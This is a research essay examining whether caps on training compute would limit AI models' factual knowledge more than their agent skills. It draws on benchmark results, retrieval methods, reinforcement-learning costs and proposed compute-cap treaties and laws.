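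With the database, the small model came close in factual precision to Llama 2 7B, which has 18 times as many parameters, though two thirds of the small model's claims still had no support. Its scores on general language tests matched those of the ordinary model. By the usual formula, training the small model took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and marking the text with an 8-billion-parameter model took perhaps another 10^20. Training Llama 2 7B took about 8 × 10^22, roughly 500 times the total. The database made almost no difference on a test of completing short factual statements, where the small model got the first token right 34.6% of the time with it and 34.5% without it, compared with 44.4% for Llama 2 7B.

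The method also handles only facts that fit the pattern of a subject, a relation and a value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later project from the same university, loosens this restriction. Its database stores any marked span of text, and the model searches it with the list of numbers that represents its current position instead of writing a query. The researchers trained a 360-million-parameter model on 90 billion tokens of web text, and their largest database has 2.2 billion entries. If each entry were a different 10-bit fact, storing them all at 2 bits per parameter would take 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the model has.

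Feldman and colleagues report that their 360-million-parameter model matches OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version of SimpleQA. Those two models answered without looking anything up, and refusals may have lowered their scores, but the result is still striking for a model small enough to fit on a phone. These databases hold readable text that anyone can correct, unlike the memory banks that Pouransari and colleagues built from parameters.

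Singh and colleagues' results help explain why such databases work. Models that searched text from their own pretraining, which they had already seen but could not recall, got 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching new text.

### What search replaces

Search works best for specific facts that someone has written down, such as founding years and birth dates, when the question names the subject. Even for these facts, search has drawbacks that closed-book recall avoids.

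Search takes computing time. At two operations per parameter per token, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 50-token answer without search. Jan-nano uses as much to read 5,000 tokens of search results. A 9-billion-parameter agent that reads 95,000 tokens, the point at which the *Jais 3* test software clears old results, uses about 40 times as much. Goedecke argues that adding a brief summary from search takes orders of magnitude less compute than running a model that already knows the facts. That holds for a brief summary but not for a long search. A cap on training compute doesn't count the compute used for search, so search lets a developer move the compute needed for knowledge from training to use.

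A model working offline can't search the web, but a local copy of reference text can replace much of what search provides. The text of English Wikipedia takes up about 27 gigabytes at six bytes a word. A large model has no advantage in knowing what private documents say, because it never trained on them. Queries sent to an outside search engine can also reveal what the user is working on.

False pages are a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule of always searching assumes reliable results. When they replaced 10% of the results with failed searches, the trained models lost only about 2 points, but a failed search is easier to recognize than a convincing false page. A model with little stored knowledge also has less to check a false page against. On SEAL-0, a test with noisy and conflicting search results, *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports 41.4% for a 3-billion-parameter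 model. Pang and colleagues report 50.0% for their 9-billion-parameter agent and 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Several kinds of knowledge have to be in the model before it searches:

- The language of the question and the technical terms of the field, without which it can neither write a good query nor understand the page.
- A rough map of the subject, so that it can think of candidates when a question describes something without naming it.
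- Enough background to suspect that something needs checking. A model that drafts a contract won't look for a recent change in the law if nothing suggests to it that the law might have changed.
- A sense of what is plausible and which sources deserve trust.
- Know-how that no page states, such as an experienced engineer's feeling that a test result looks too clean. Models probably pick up some of this from thousands of examples, which is why Goedecke worries about stripping the examples out.

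The search tests described here can't measure the last item, because they ask for short answers that someone has published.

Much of the rest is common knowledge, and small models' scores on the easiest tiers of Li's probes show that they already have a good deal of it. The rare facts they lack are the ones a search engine can supply most easily, as long as the model can work out what to search for.

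## How well small models act as agents

Looking up a fact is a short task for an agent. The claim that a cap on training compute does not limit how a model acts depends on small models doing longer tasks well, such as repairing a program or setting up a server.

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a surrounding program called the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or runs out of steps or time. To succeed, the model has to write commands that the harness can execute, find and fix its own mistakes, and keep working toward the goal for dozens of steps.

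An agent's success on long tasks depends heavily on whether it repairs its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a damaging mistake in 5% of its steps. It completes a 30-step task 21% of the time if it never repairs a mistake, and 74% of the time if it repairs four out of five.

Most benchmarks record only whether the final result passes a check, so a single score mixes all these abilities. Researchers measure task length separately, usually as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They have published these time horizons mainly for frontier models, so the evidence on small models consists mostly of pass rates. The scores below come from programming and command-line work, where a program can check the result, and may not carry over to customer service or using desktop software.

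### Agent scores beside factual scores

SWE-bench Pro tests agents on making changes to existing software projects, and Terminal-Bench tests them on command-line tasks. The last column of the table gives each model's score on Li's factual probes. A dash marks a missing score.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Factual probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
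| Tmax-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | — | 33 | 44.1 (its base model) |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 billion | 4 billion | 13.8 | — | 45.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 51.2 | 41.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 53.5 | 59.3 | — |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 35.7 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 44.6 | 40.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 49.5 | 51.5 | — |
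| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 50.9 | 52.5 | 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not published | not published | 57.1 | 59.3 | 71.1 |

All the agent scores except Tmax-9B's come from Alibaba's model cards, which are copied on two Hugging Face pages, including *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 6bit*. Alibaba has an interest in how its rivals look on those cards, and no one independent has confirmed the scores.

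Qwen3.5-27B scores almost the same on SWE-bench Pro as the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family, but the larger model leads by 13 points on the factual probes. This is what one would expect if agent skill needs far fewer parameters than factual knowledge does. Terminal-Bench fits this pattern less well, since the larger model leads there by 11 points. The next version of the small model, Qwen3.6-27B, overtook the larger one on both SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

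The 27-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters on every token, while the 397-billion-parameter model uses only 17 billion. If Alibaba trained both on the same amount of text, the smaller model took 1.6 times as much compute to pretrain. The comparison is evidence that software work needs few stored facts, but not that it needs little compute.

The two Gemma models know about the same amount, but their scores on SWE-bench Pro differ by 22 points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 31 points higher than the weaker Gemma, although it has even fewer active parameters. Among models of roughly 30 billion parameters, training therefore seems to matter more than size.

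Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer a good stand-in for the strongest models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark, the best systems on the leaderboard reach 87.4% and the strongest models below 10 billion parameters reach 28.8%.

### How much the harness matters

Part of that gap comes from the harness, the software around the model. Suvarna and colleagues ran the same models in four harnesses on TBLite, an easier set of 100 terminal tasks. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 in one harness and 25.0 in another. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, ranged from 72.8 to 84.2. It scored highest in the harness where Tmax-9B scored lowest, which requires the model to send keystrokes to a live terminal, a hard task for small models. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for small agents, also reports that rewriting the prompts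 helps small models most.

Different laboratories also get different results for the same model. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training as a terminal agent. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training raised the model's score on TBLite from 49.4 to 65.6. Suvarna and colleagues measured 42.0 for the base model and 55.1 for Tmax-9B. Ivison and colleagues had removed a few tasks that their system could not run, and they found that the speed of the machine hosting the tasks affects how often an agent runs out of time. A ten-point difference between two small agents in different reports may therefore reflect only how they were tested.

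### One attempt or thirty-two

A low pass rate can mean a model can't do most of the tasks, or that it can do them only some of the time. To tell these apart, Suvarna and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 32 attempts at every task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. They then had each model read the logs of Qwen3.5-9B's attempts and pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded.

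| | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, best of 32 as picked by itself | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, best of 32 as picked by GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, at least one success in 32 | 85.0 | 56.2 |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 72.8 | 62.3 |

Given enough tries, the 9-billion-parameter model solves more of the easier tasks than GLM-5.2 solves in one try. This helps only if the user can reliably recognise a successful attempt, for example with a good set of tests. When the small model judges its own attempts, it recovers less than a third of the possible gain on TBLite. On one task, it succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. Even when GLM-5.2 is the judge, the small model's 32 attempts give a worse result than a single attempt by GLM-5.2.

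The small model's 32 attempts also take about seven times as much compute as one attempt by GLM-5.2, which has 40 billion active parameters, if all the attempts are equally long.

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are much worse at recognising success. Their data support this clearly on TBLite and less clearly on the harder set. On attempts by Tmax-9B or GLM-5.2 itself in the harder set, GLM-5.2 recovered 52% of the gain a perfect judge would achieve, compared with 41% to 47% for the small models. The judges could only read logs, so a small model that wrote and ran its own tests might do better.

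In the same experiment, Tmax-9B beats its base model by 13 points on TBLite with one attempt per task, but with 32 attempts it solves 84.0% of the tasks and the base model solves 85.0%. Further training made Tmax-9B more reliable on tasks the base model could already solve occasionally, but added almost nothing to the range of easier tasks it could solve. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, training raised the share of tasks it could solve from 56.2% to 61.8%, and Tmax-9B failed the remaining 38% every time.

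### Why small agents fail

The claim about compute caps depends partly on whether small agents fail because they lack facts or because they act badly. If they lack facts, search or more parameters could help. If they lose track of the goal or plan poorly, they probably need better training, unless good planning requires a large network.

Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed attempts on TBLite into types. Three types were among the most common for every model: repeating a step that hadn't helped, ignoring an explicit instruction, and not checking the result well enough. Small models made these mistakes more often than GLM-5.2 but had no distinctive type of failure. Loops caused by an overfull context (the text a model can read at one time) appeared in at most 2.8% of failures in the main harness.

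That scheme has no category for failures caused by missing knowledge. If a model tries the same wrong setting five times because it doesn't know the right one, the judge would label this as repetition. So the study can't rule out that missing knowledge caused some of the bad conduct.

Cases where the agent could easily get the information it lacked are more telling. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) examined a small model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps through their programming interfaces. The model had instructions to read an interface's documentation before using it, but it often skipped this step and guessed the parameter names. After an error, it kept guessing instead of opening the documentation. On long tasks it also lost passwords and access tokens it had already found, and used up its remaining steps fetching them again. These are failures of habit and of memory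 for the current task, which more stored knowledge about the world would not have prevented.

Planning errors made up 43 of the 163 failures counted there, or 26%, and bad formatting caused only two. The paper reports 35% for planning errors, which would fit a total of about 120, so some failures may lack a label.

Older small models failed in more basic ways. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) inspected 200 failures of models such as the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Often the model answered in prose without calling the tool it needed, or recognised that it needed a tool but wrote an invalid call. Models of that generation had far less training for tool use than Qwen3.5, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what models this small can do.

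*WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, also found a difference of degree between weaker and stronger models. When stronger models failed, they had mostly finished the task but got the result wrong. The weakest models most often failed by hitting the step limit, which caused 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. They also took more steps and wrote more invalid commands than the strong models.

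Greater size alone doesn't eliminate these habits. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) reviewed 900 trials of three models. On a task that required combining several data files, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, succeeded in 2 of 30 trials, and the much smaller Granite 4 Small succeeded in 1 of 30. Models guessed the names of tables and columns when they could have looked them up. The study attributes the differences in reliability largely to post-training. Poor results on one task are weak evidence for that, and a weak large model provides little evidence about strong ones, but the table of agent scores also supports this explanation.

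Small agents still fail some tasks after training. Tmax-9B was trained on thousands of terminal tasks, yet it failed all 32 attempts at more than a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. It may need knowledge of particular software, broader abstractions of the kind Goedecke describes, or more practice, and nobody has determined how much each matters. One way to find out would be to give the agent the relevant manual pages in advance and count how many of the unsolved tasks it then completes.

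### The case for small agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by researchers at Nvidia, argues that most agent systems use a language model for a few specialised tasks, which it repeats with little variation. It argues that small models are powerful enough for many of these tasks, better suited to them and "necessarily more economical". For applications that need general conversation, it recommends combining models of different sizes. The researchers describe their position as a value statement.

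The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) extends this position. It recommends small models as the default for most agent systems and large ones for the hardest cases, such as long chains of reasoning, safety-critical judgment and long documents. Its main argument is that agents usually wait on tools and on the flow of data between them, so a lack of encyclopedic knowledge rarely holds them back.

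Results on business tasks are less encouraging. *Reason-Plan-ReAct* (2025) tests agents on complex enterprise tasks, and models below 10 billion parameters never scored above 0.11 on the hard versions. They answered before doing the work, or carried out steps in the wrong order, for example by filtering a database before loading it. The models had no extra training for these tasks, so the results don't directly test the Nvidia position, which concerns specialised models.

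Mixing models of different sizes also requires a way to decide which jobs go to the large one. The method that takes the least compute is to ask the small model whether it expects to succeed. Suvarna and colleagues asked their models for this estimate before each task. On TBLite, the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate by 38 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 22 for Tmax-9B and 13 for GLM-5.2. Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success on one task that it failed in all 32 attempts. A system that relied on its estimates would leave many jobs with the small model that should go to the large one.

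The economic argument for small models is also weaker when they need many attempts, as the comparison of 32 attempts with one shows. It is strongest for short, repetitive jobs that they get right the first time.

The Nvidia paper is about which model should handle each call within a system that people designed, so one can accept its position and still doubt that a small model could run a long project by itself. The agents that worry supporters of a compute cap have to divide up the work themselves and notice when a part has gone wrong, and small models do worst at these tasks in the terminal tests.

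### What the "Pro" models know

OpenAI sells several of its models in an ordinary version and a more expensive "Pro" version for demanding work. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that the Pro versions know hardly any more facts than the ordinary ones, which suggests that any advantage they have on such work doesn't come from being larger.

| Model | Ordinary version | Pro version | Implied ratio of sizes |
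|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 77.0% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.0% | 68.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 77.8% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 83.4% | 1.1 |

For three of the four pairs, the Pro version scores about one point higher, which corresponds to 1.1 to 1.2 times as many parameters on the fitted line. GPT-5.4 Pro is the exception. The line's estimate for any single model can be off by a factor of three, so Li doesn't conclude much from that case, and the ratios near 1 are just as uncertain.

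A second test supports the idea that at least one pair shares the same parameters. Independently trained models rarely make the same mistake about an obscure fact. On the two tiers Li used for this test, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions they both got wrong. The median for models from different companies was zero. GPT-5.4 and its Pro version gave the same wrong answer to only 10% of the questions they both got wrong, which suggests a common ancestor with more separate training afterwards.

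Li attributes the Pro versions' gains to extra post-training and more computing time per answer. This fits the data, but the probes contain no agent tasks, so they don't show whether the Pro versions are better agents, or by how much. They show only that the higher price of GPT-5 Pro doesn't buy a larger store of facts. They also aren't evidence about small networks, because GPT-5 is already very large by Li's estimate, and extra thinking time may do more for a network with broad knowledge and many skills.

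The probes also show that thinking before answering helps most on factual questions of medium difficulty and doesn't help on the hardest tier. Thinking can help a model recall a fact it has partly learned, but it can't supply one the model never learned.

### What it costs to train an agent

Most of the improvement in agents seems to come from reinforcement learning. In *T1* (2026), a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, gained 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from training on worked examples and another 14.6 from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes a large share of training compute, a cap on that compute would limit how a model acts as well as what it knows.

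Reinforcement learning can make a small model a better agent with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples first, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5 to 29.6. The run took one to two days on eight servers with Nvidia H100 chips. With eight chips per server and at most about 10^15 operations per second per chip, the run used no more than 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining Qwen3-8B, a model of nearly the same size, took about 150 times as much.

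Counting tokens gives an even lower figure. The run had 500 training steps, each with 8 tasks and 32 attempts per task, which makes 128,000 attempts of at most 65,536 tokens. Generating a token and then training on it takes eight operations per parameter, so

8 × 9 × 10^9 × 128,000 × 65,536 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

The two figures differ because chips ran below peak speed or sat idle while commands finished, and because the program discarded some attempts. In about 40% of cases, the model failed every attempt at a task and had nothing to learn from.

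The small model's training also relied on larger models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the 13,565 training tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol audited them and repaired the flawed ones. The audit found that 76% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 11% gave away the answer. A model trained on the unrepaired tasks could have been rewarded for incorrect work. Ivison and colleagues also report strong gains when the model being trained generated its own tasks, so a stronger model appears to be helpful but not essential.

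Post-training adds a larger share of compute for larger models. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to post-train R1, which is at most 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If R1 has about 40 billion active parameters, as GLM-5.2 does, and saw about 17 trillion tokens in pretraining, as Trinity Large did, then pretraining took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP and post-training added at most 13%. R1's post-training was mainly on reasoning problems, and an attempt at one is much shorter than a long project.

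A simple comparison shows how the share could grow. Reinforcement learning takes about eight operations per parameter for each token, and pretraining takes six. The size of the model cancels out, so

reinforcement learning ÷ pretraining = (8 × tokens in attempts) / (6 × tokens of pretraining text).

Training on attempts takes as much compute as pretraining when the attempts contain three quarters as many tokens as the pretraining text. For Qwen3-8B, which was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, that is 27 trillion tokens of attempts. The terminal run used at most 8.4 billion. If each attempt were 10 million tokens long, as a project lasting days might require, 2.7 million attempts would take as much compute as pretraining.

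Developers have reasons to spend a larger share of compute on reinforcement learning. Skill on shorter tasks doesn't carry over fully to longer ones, and *T1* recommends testing the two separately because higher scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 did not reliably mean higher scores on its long-horizon counterpart. Models also fail at longer tasks more often, so they need more attempts to find successes to learn from. But developers can reduce the number of attempts by breaking long tasks into shorter ones, rewarding partial progress, or starting from worked examples by a stronger agent. Frontier developers rarely publish how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how far reinforcement learning's share has already risen.

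## What a cap on training compute would bound

A compute cap limits the product of a model's size and the number of tokens it trains on. To turn a cap into a model size, one has to assume how many tokens the developer uses per parameter. A common rule of thumb is 20. With D = 20 × N, the formula C = 6 × N × D becomes

C = 120 × N², or N = √(C / 120)

At 10^24 FLOP, this gives 91 billion parameters. Ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times (√10) as many parameters. According to the line Li fitted in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, that would add 8 points of factual recall, half of what ten times the parameters would add.

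### From FLOP to parameters

The table applies the formula to four caps. The sparse columns assume 30 total parameters for each active one, about the ratio in Trinity Large, so the formula becomes N = √(C / 4). The recall columns show the score that Li's line predicts for a model of that size.

| Cap (FLOP) | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | Predicted recall | Dense, 40 tokens per parameter | Sparse, 20 tokens per parameter | Predicted recall |
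|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 55% | 65 billion | 500 billion | 67% |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 63% | 200 billion | 1.6 trillion | 75% |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 71% | 650 billion | 5 trillion | 83% |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 79% | 2 trillion | 16 trillion | 91% |

Under a compute cap, training on more tokens per parameter means training a smaller model. Meta used 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, close to the ratio in the fourth column. Alibaba used 4,500 for Qwen3-8B, and at that ratio 10^24 FLOP would train a dense model of only 6 billion parameters.

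A sparse design adds about 12 points of predicted recall at every cap, more than a dense model gains from ten times the compute. A developer who wants the model to know more under a fixed cap would therefore change the architecture first. However, a sparse model needs more memory and more text. The one with 5 trillion parameters would train on 100 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Qwen3-8B was trained on, so the developer might run out of good text before reaching the cap.

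The predictions are rough, and beyond 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of Li's largest open model, the line is an extrapolation.

### Thresholds in law and proposed caps

Developers who exceed the compute thresholds in current law take on extra duties, but they are not forbidden to train the model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and poses a systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26.

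In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. California and New York have since passed laws that use the same threshold to identify the frontier models they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor of California requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to make it possible to replace the metric as well as the number.

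All these rules depend on what developers report. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures. Chips that count their own operations could provide one, but he cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely.

Caps on training compute exist only as proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft, modelled partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Two later proposals set numerical limits and define what counts towards them.

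*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, gives example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. Companies would also register every training run above 10^25 FLOP. The stated aim is to hold AI's general capability to roughly the human level. Aguirre expects that "Tool AI" would still be an enormous industry under the caps. His compute totals include data preparation, the training of the original model if a model is fine-tuned, and the training of the teacher if it is distilled.

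The strictest numbers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China with three limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
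- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring.

They define a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, and they list reinforcement learning as an example. Their treaty would also place all clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at peak speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

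Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires. They estimate that training DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both figures exceed their cap but are below the EU's threshold and far below Aguirre's limit. An industry building tool-like AI could not train a new R1 under Scher and colleagues' cap, but under Aguirre's limit it could train a model with 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

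### Which models fit below each cap

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family offers a rough test. The table assumes that each model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3-8B was, and leaves out post-training. The scores are those quoted earlier.

| Model | Active parameters | Estimated pretraining (FLOP) | Factual probes | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 40.5 |
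| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 64.7 | 50.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 41.6 |

Only the first model falls below MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The 397-billion-parameter model took nearly six times as much compute by this estimate, and it scores 10 points higher on facts, 6 higher on software repairs and 12 higher on terminal tasks. So within one family, models trained with less compute have weaker agent skills as well as less knowledge, and the two differences are about the same size. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has as many active parameters as the smallest model in the table, nearly matches the previous version's 397-billion-parameter model on both agent tests. If Alibaba did not train it on far more text, better training closed most of the gap in agent skills without much more compute.

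Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a sparse model could know about as much as DeepSeek V3, which fails mainly on the most obscure of Li's questions. VibeThinker-3B shows that strong performance on contest mathematics is well within this cap. It is less certain that a model under the cap could solve hard programming problems, on which VibeThinker-3B trails the best models. Agents would be useful but well behind today's best.

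A cap of 10^25 FLOP would leave room for capable agents. GLM-5.2, which has 40 billion active parameters, would fit under this cap, at about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, if it was also trained on 36 trillion tokens. It scores 72.2% on Li's probes and solves nearly three times as many tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 as the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

**10^26 FLOP and above.** The sparse column predicts 83% recall at 10^26, about the score of GPT-5.5, the best ordinary model that Li tested. Reasoning and agent skill are harder to estimate at this level because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how much compute they use, so it is unclear whether the strongest current agents would fit under a cap at this level. Aguirre's 10^27 cap would mainly restrict later models.

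### Why a cap might mostly limit knowledge

Nobody seems to have published the claim that a cap on training compute would limit what a model knows but have little effect on how it acts. Li comes closest, arguing that developers can compress skills, but not facts, into fewer parameters. Applying this to regulation is an inference from his results and the evidence on small models and search. If the inference is right, a developer who has to cut compute can give up stored facts and keep most of the skill.

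A developer can also move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning within a single cap and lose little recall. Suppose a developer with 10^24 FLOP uses nine tenths for pretraining and one tenth for reinforcement learning. The dense model shrinks from 91 to 87 billion parameters, and its predicted recall falls by less than half a point, a loss of a few obscure facts. At eight operations per parameter per token, the remaining 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 144 billion tokens of attempts, 17 times as many as in the run that made Qwen3.5-9B a better terminal agent.

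If reasoning scores keep rising at a fixed model size while factual recall stays flat, as in Li's comparison, a fixed cap on training compute will limit a model's skill less each year but will continue to limit how many facts it knows.

That last step has a weak point because a cap limits FLOP, not total parameters. For a given number of active parameters, recall has risen by about 10 points a year, more than a dense model gains from ten times the compute. Some of this rise may come from longer training, which would count toward a cap, but sparse designs also let a model know more under the same cap, at least until developers run short of memory or text.

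### How a cap could limit conduct as well

The strongest agents come from companies with some of the largest computing budgets, and they are far ahead of the best small models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This is the most direct evidence that compute affects how a model acts, but the lead also reflects those companies' larger staffs, better training tasks and better software around the model. The Qwen comparison above suggests that training methods explain part of the gap, though nobody outside these companies can say how much.

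Reinforcement learning also counts towards the cap, and MIRI's separate limit on post-training applies to it directly. That limit would barely affect training on short tasks. The terminal-agent run on Qwen3.5-9B, for example, used at most about a ninth of what it allows. But if one attempt at a long project takes 10 million tokens, the limit of 10^23 FLOP covers only about 14,000 attempts by the 87-billion-parameter model in the example. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 might have exceeded the limit. A cap would therefore restrict conduct most in agents that have to learn from long, mostly unsuccessful projects, which are also the agents that supporters of a cap worry about most.

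A cap on future training also stops developers from building stronger teachers. Under Aguirre's counting rule, the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher counts toward the distilled model's total, so developers can't use distillation to get around the limit. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, this rule makes little difference to a model like VibeThinker-3B, but with a cap of 10^24, even a teacher trained with as little compute as Trinity Large would put it over the limit.

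Broad knowledge may be part of what makes an agent dangerous, because it helps an unsupervised agent connect facts from fields that nobody told it to combine. It may also be why large models kept their lead on LiveBrowseComp. If so, limiting what a model knows also limits how it acts, and the two are less separate than the claim requires.

A cap on training compute removes the most obscure knowledge first. A model with the recall of DeepSeek V3 would keep nearly everything that textbooks repeat. So if broad general knowledge makes an agent dangerous, a cap at 10^24 FLOP would leave most of that knowledge in place. A less knowledgeable agent does depend more on search, so a search provider could notice what it is doing, unless the agent uses a local copy of reference text instead.

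### Whether the cap keeps working

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written at MIRI, gives two conditions for a cap to restrain AI. Developers must need large, monitored clusters to train advanced models, and the models they can train below the cap must remain harmless. If how a model acts depends little on its training compute, the second condition may fail even when everybody obeys the cap.

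Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help to build a model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. A model trained below the cap may be a poor agent when its developer releases it and a much better one after someone else's post-training, as Tmax-9B was on terminal tasks. To satisfy Barnett's condition, a regulator would therefore have to judge what a model could become, which testing the released version doesn't settle.

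Better algorithms also make a cap less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a factor of 3, a developer could achieve with 10^24 FLOP what took 10^25 about two years earlier. At a factor of 60, the same reduction would take about seven months. The range is too wide for planning, and Li's comparison suggests that the rate also differs between reasoning and factual knowledge.

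Scher and colleagues write that limiting only computing power would let capabilities improve through better algorithms, so their treaty also restricts research that makes general models more capable. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. These restrictions limit scientific freedom more than any other part of the proposal and are the hardest to verify, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

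The returns to compute also diminish, according to Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They start from a published formula for the lowest loss a developer can reach with compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7 in the loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss is 0.20 at 10^24 FLOP, 0.14 at 10^25, 0.10 at 10^26 and 0.07 at 10^27. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts this remainder by 30%, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

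Gundlach and colleagues then compare a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 with leading companies whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. With their figures, the gap in loss between their models widens until a little more than three years after the small budget was last enough to build a leading model, then narrows. They conclude that "simply restricting total compute may not suffice" to keep advanced capabilities from spreading.

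Gundlach and colleagues' model is weaker evidence about agents than about text prediction. It treats capability as a function of loss, which averages over all tokens, so it can't distinguish predicting a founding year from predicting a step in a plan. They also show that the leading companies keep their advantage for longer on tasks that need several correct steps in a row, as agent work does. They are unsure whether the model holds for reinforcement learning, and they note that in competitive games a developer with ever more compute might keep pulling ahead. In their data on real models, the best cheap models caught up with the best models overall on a test of exam questions, but a comparison by parameter count was inconclusive.

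Diminishing returns therefore only partly support the claim. They suggest that a capped model would soon predict ordinary text almost as well as an uncapped one, but they don't show that it would do as well in a long project or against an opponent.

### Tests, limits on use and filtered training data

Regulators could supplement a cap on training compute with other measures. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest using capability tests to adjust the cap, so that regulators would lower it when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. They reject tests as the main trigger because a test can only detect dangers that its designers thought of.

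How far the cap moved would depend largely on the tests it was tied to. A cap tied to obscure facts would hardly move, while one tied to graduate-level science questions would fall fast. A cap meant to limit conduct would have to be tied to long agent tasks, which are slow to run and can give different results in different laboratories. Barnett also notes that nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy of a trained model has been deleted, so a government that finds a dangerous ability after training can't fully undo the training.

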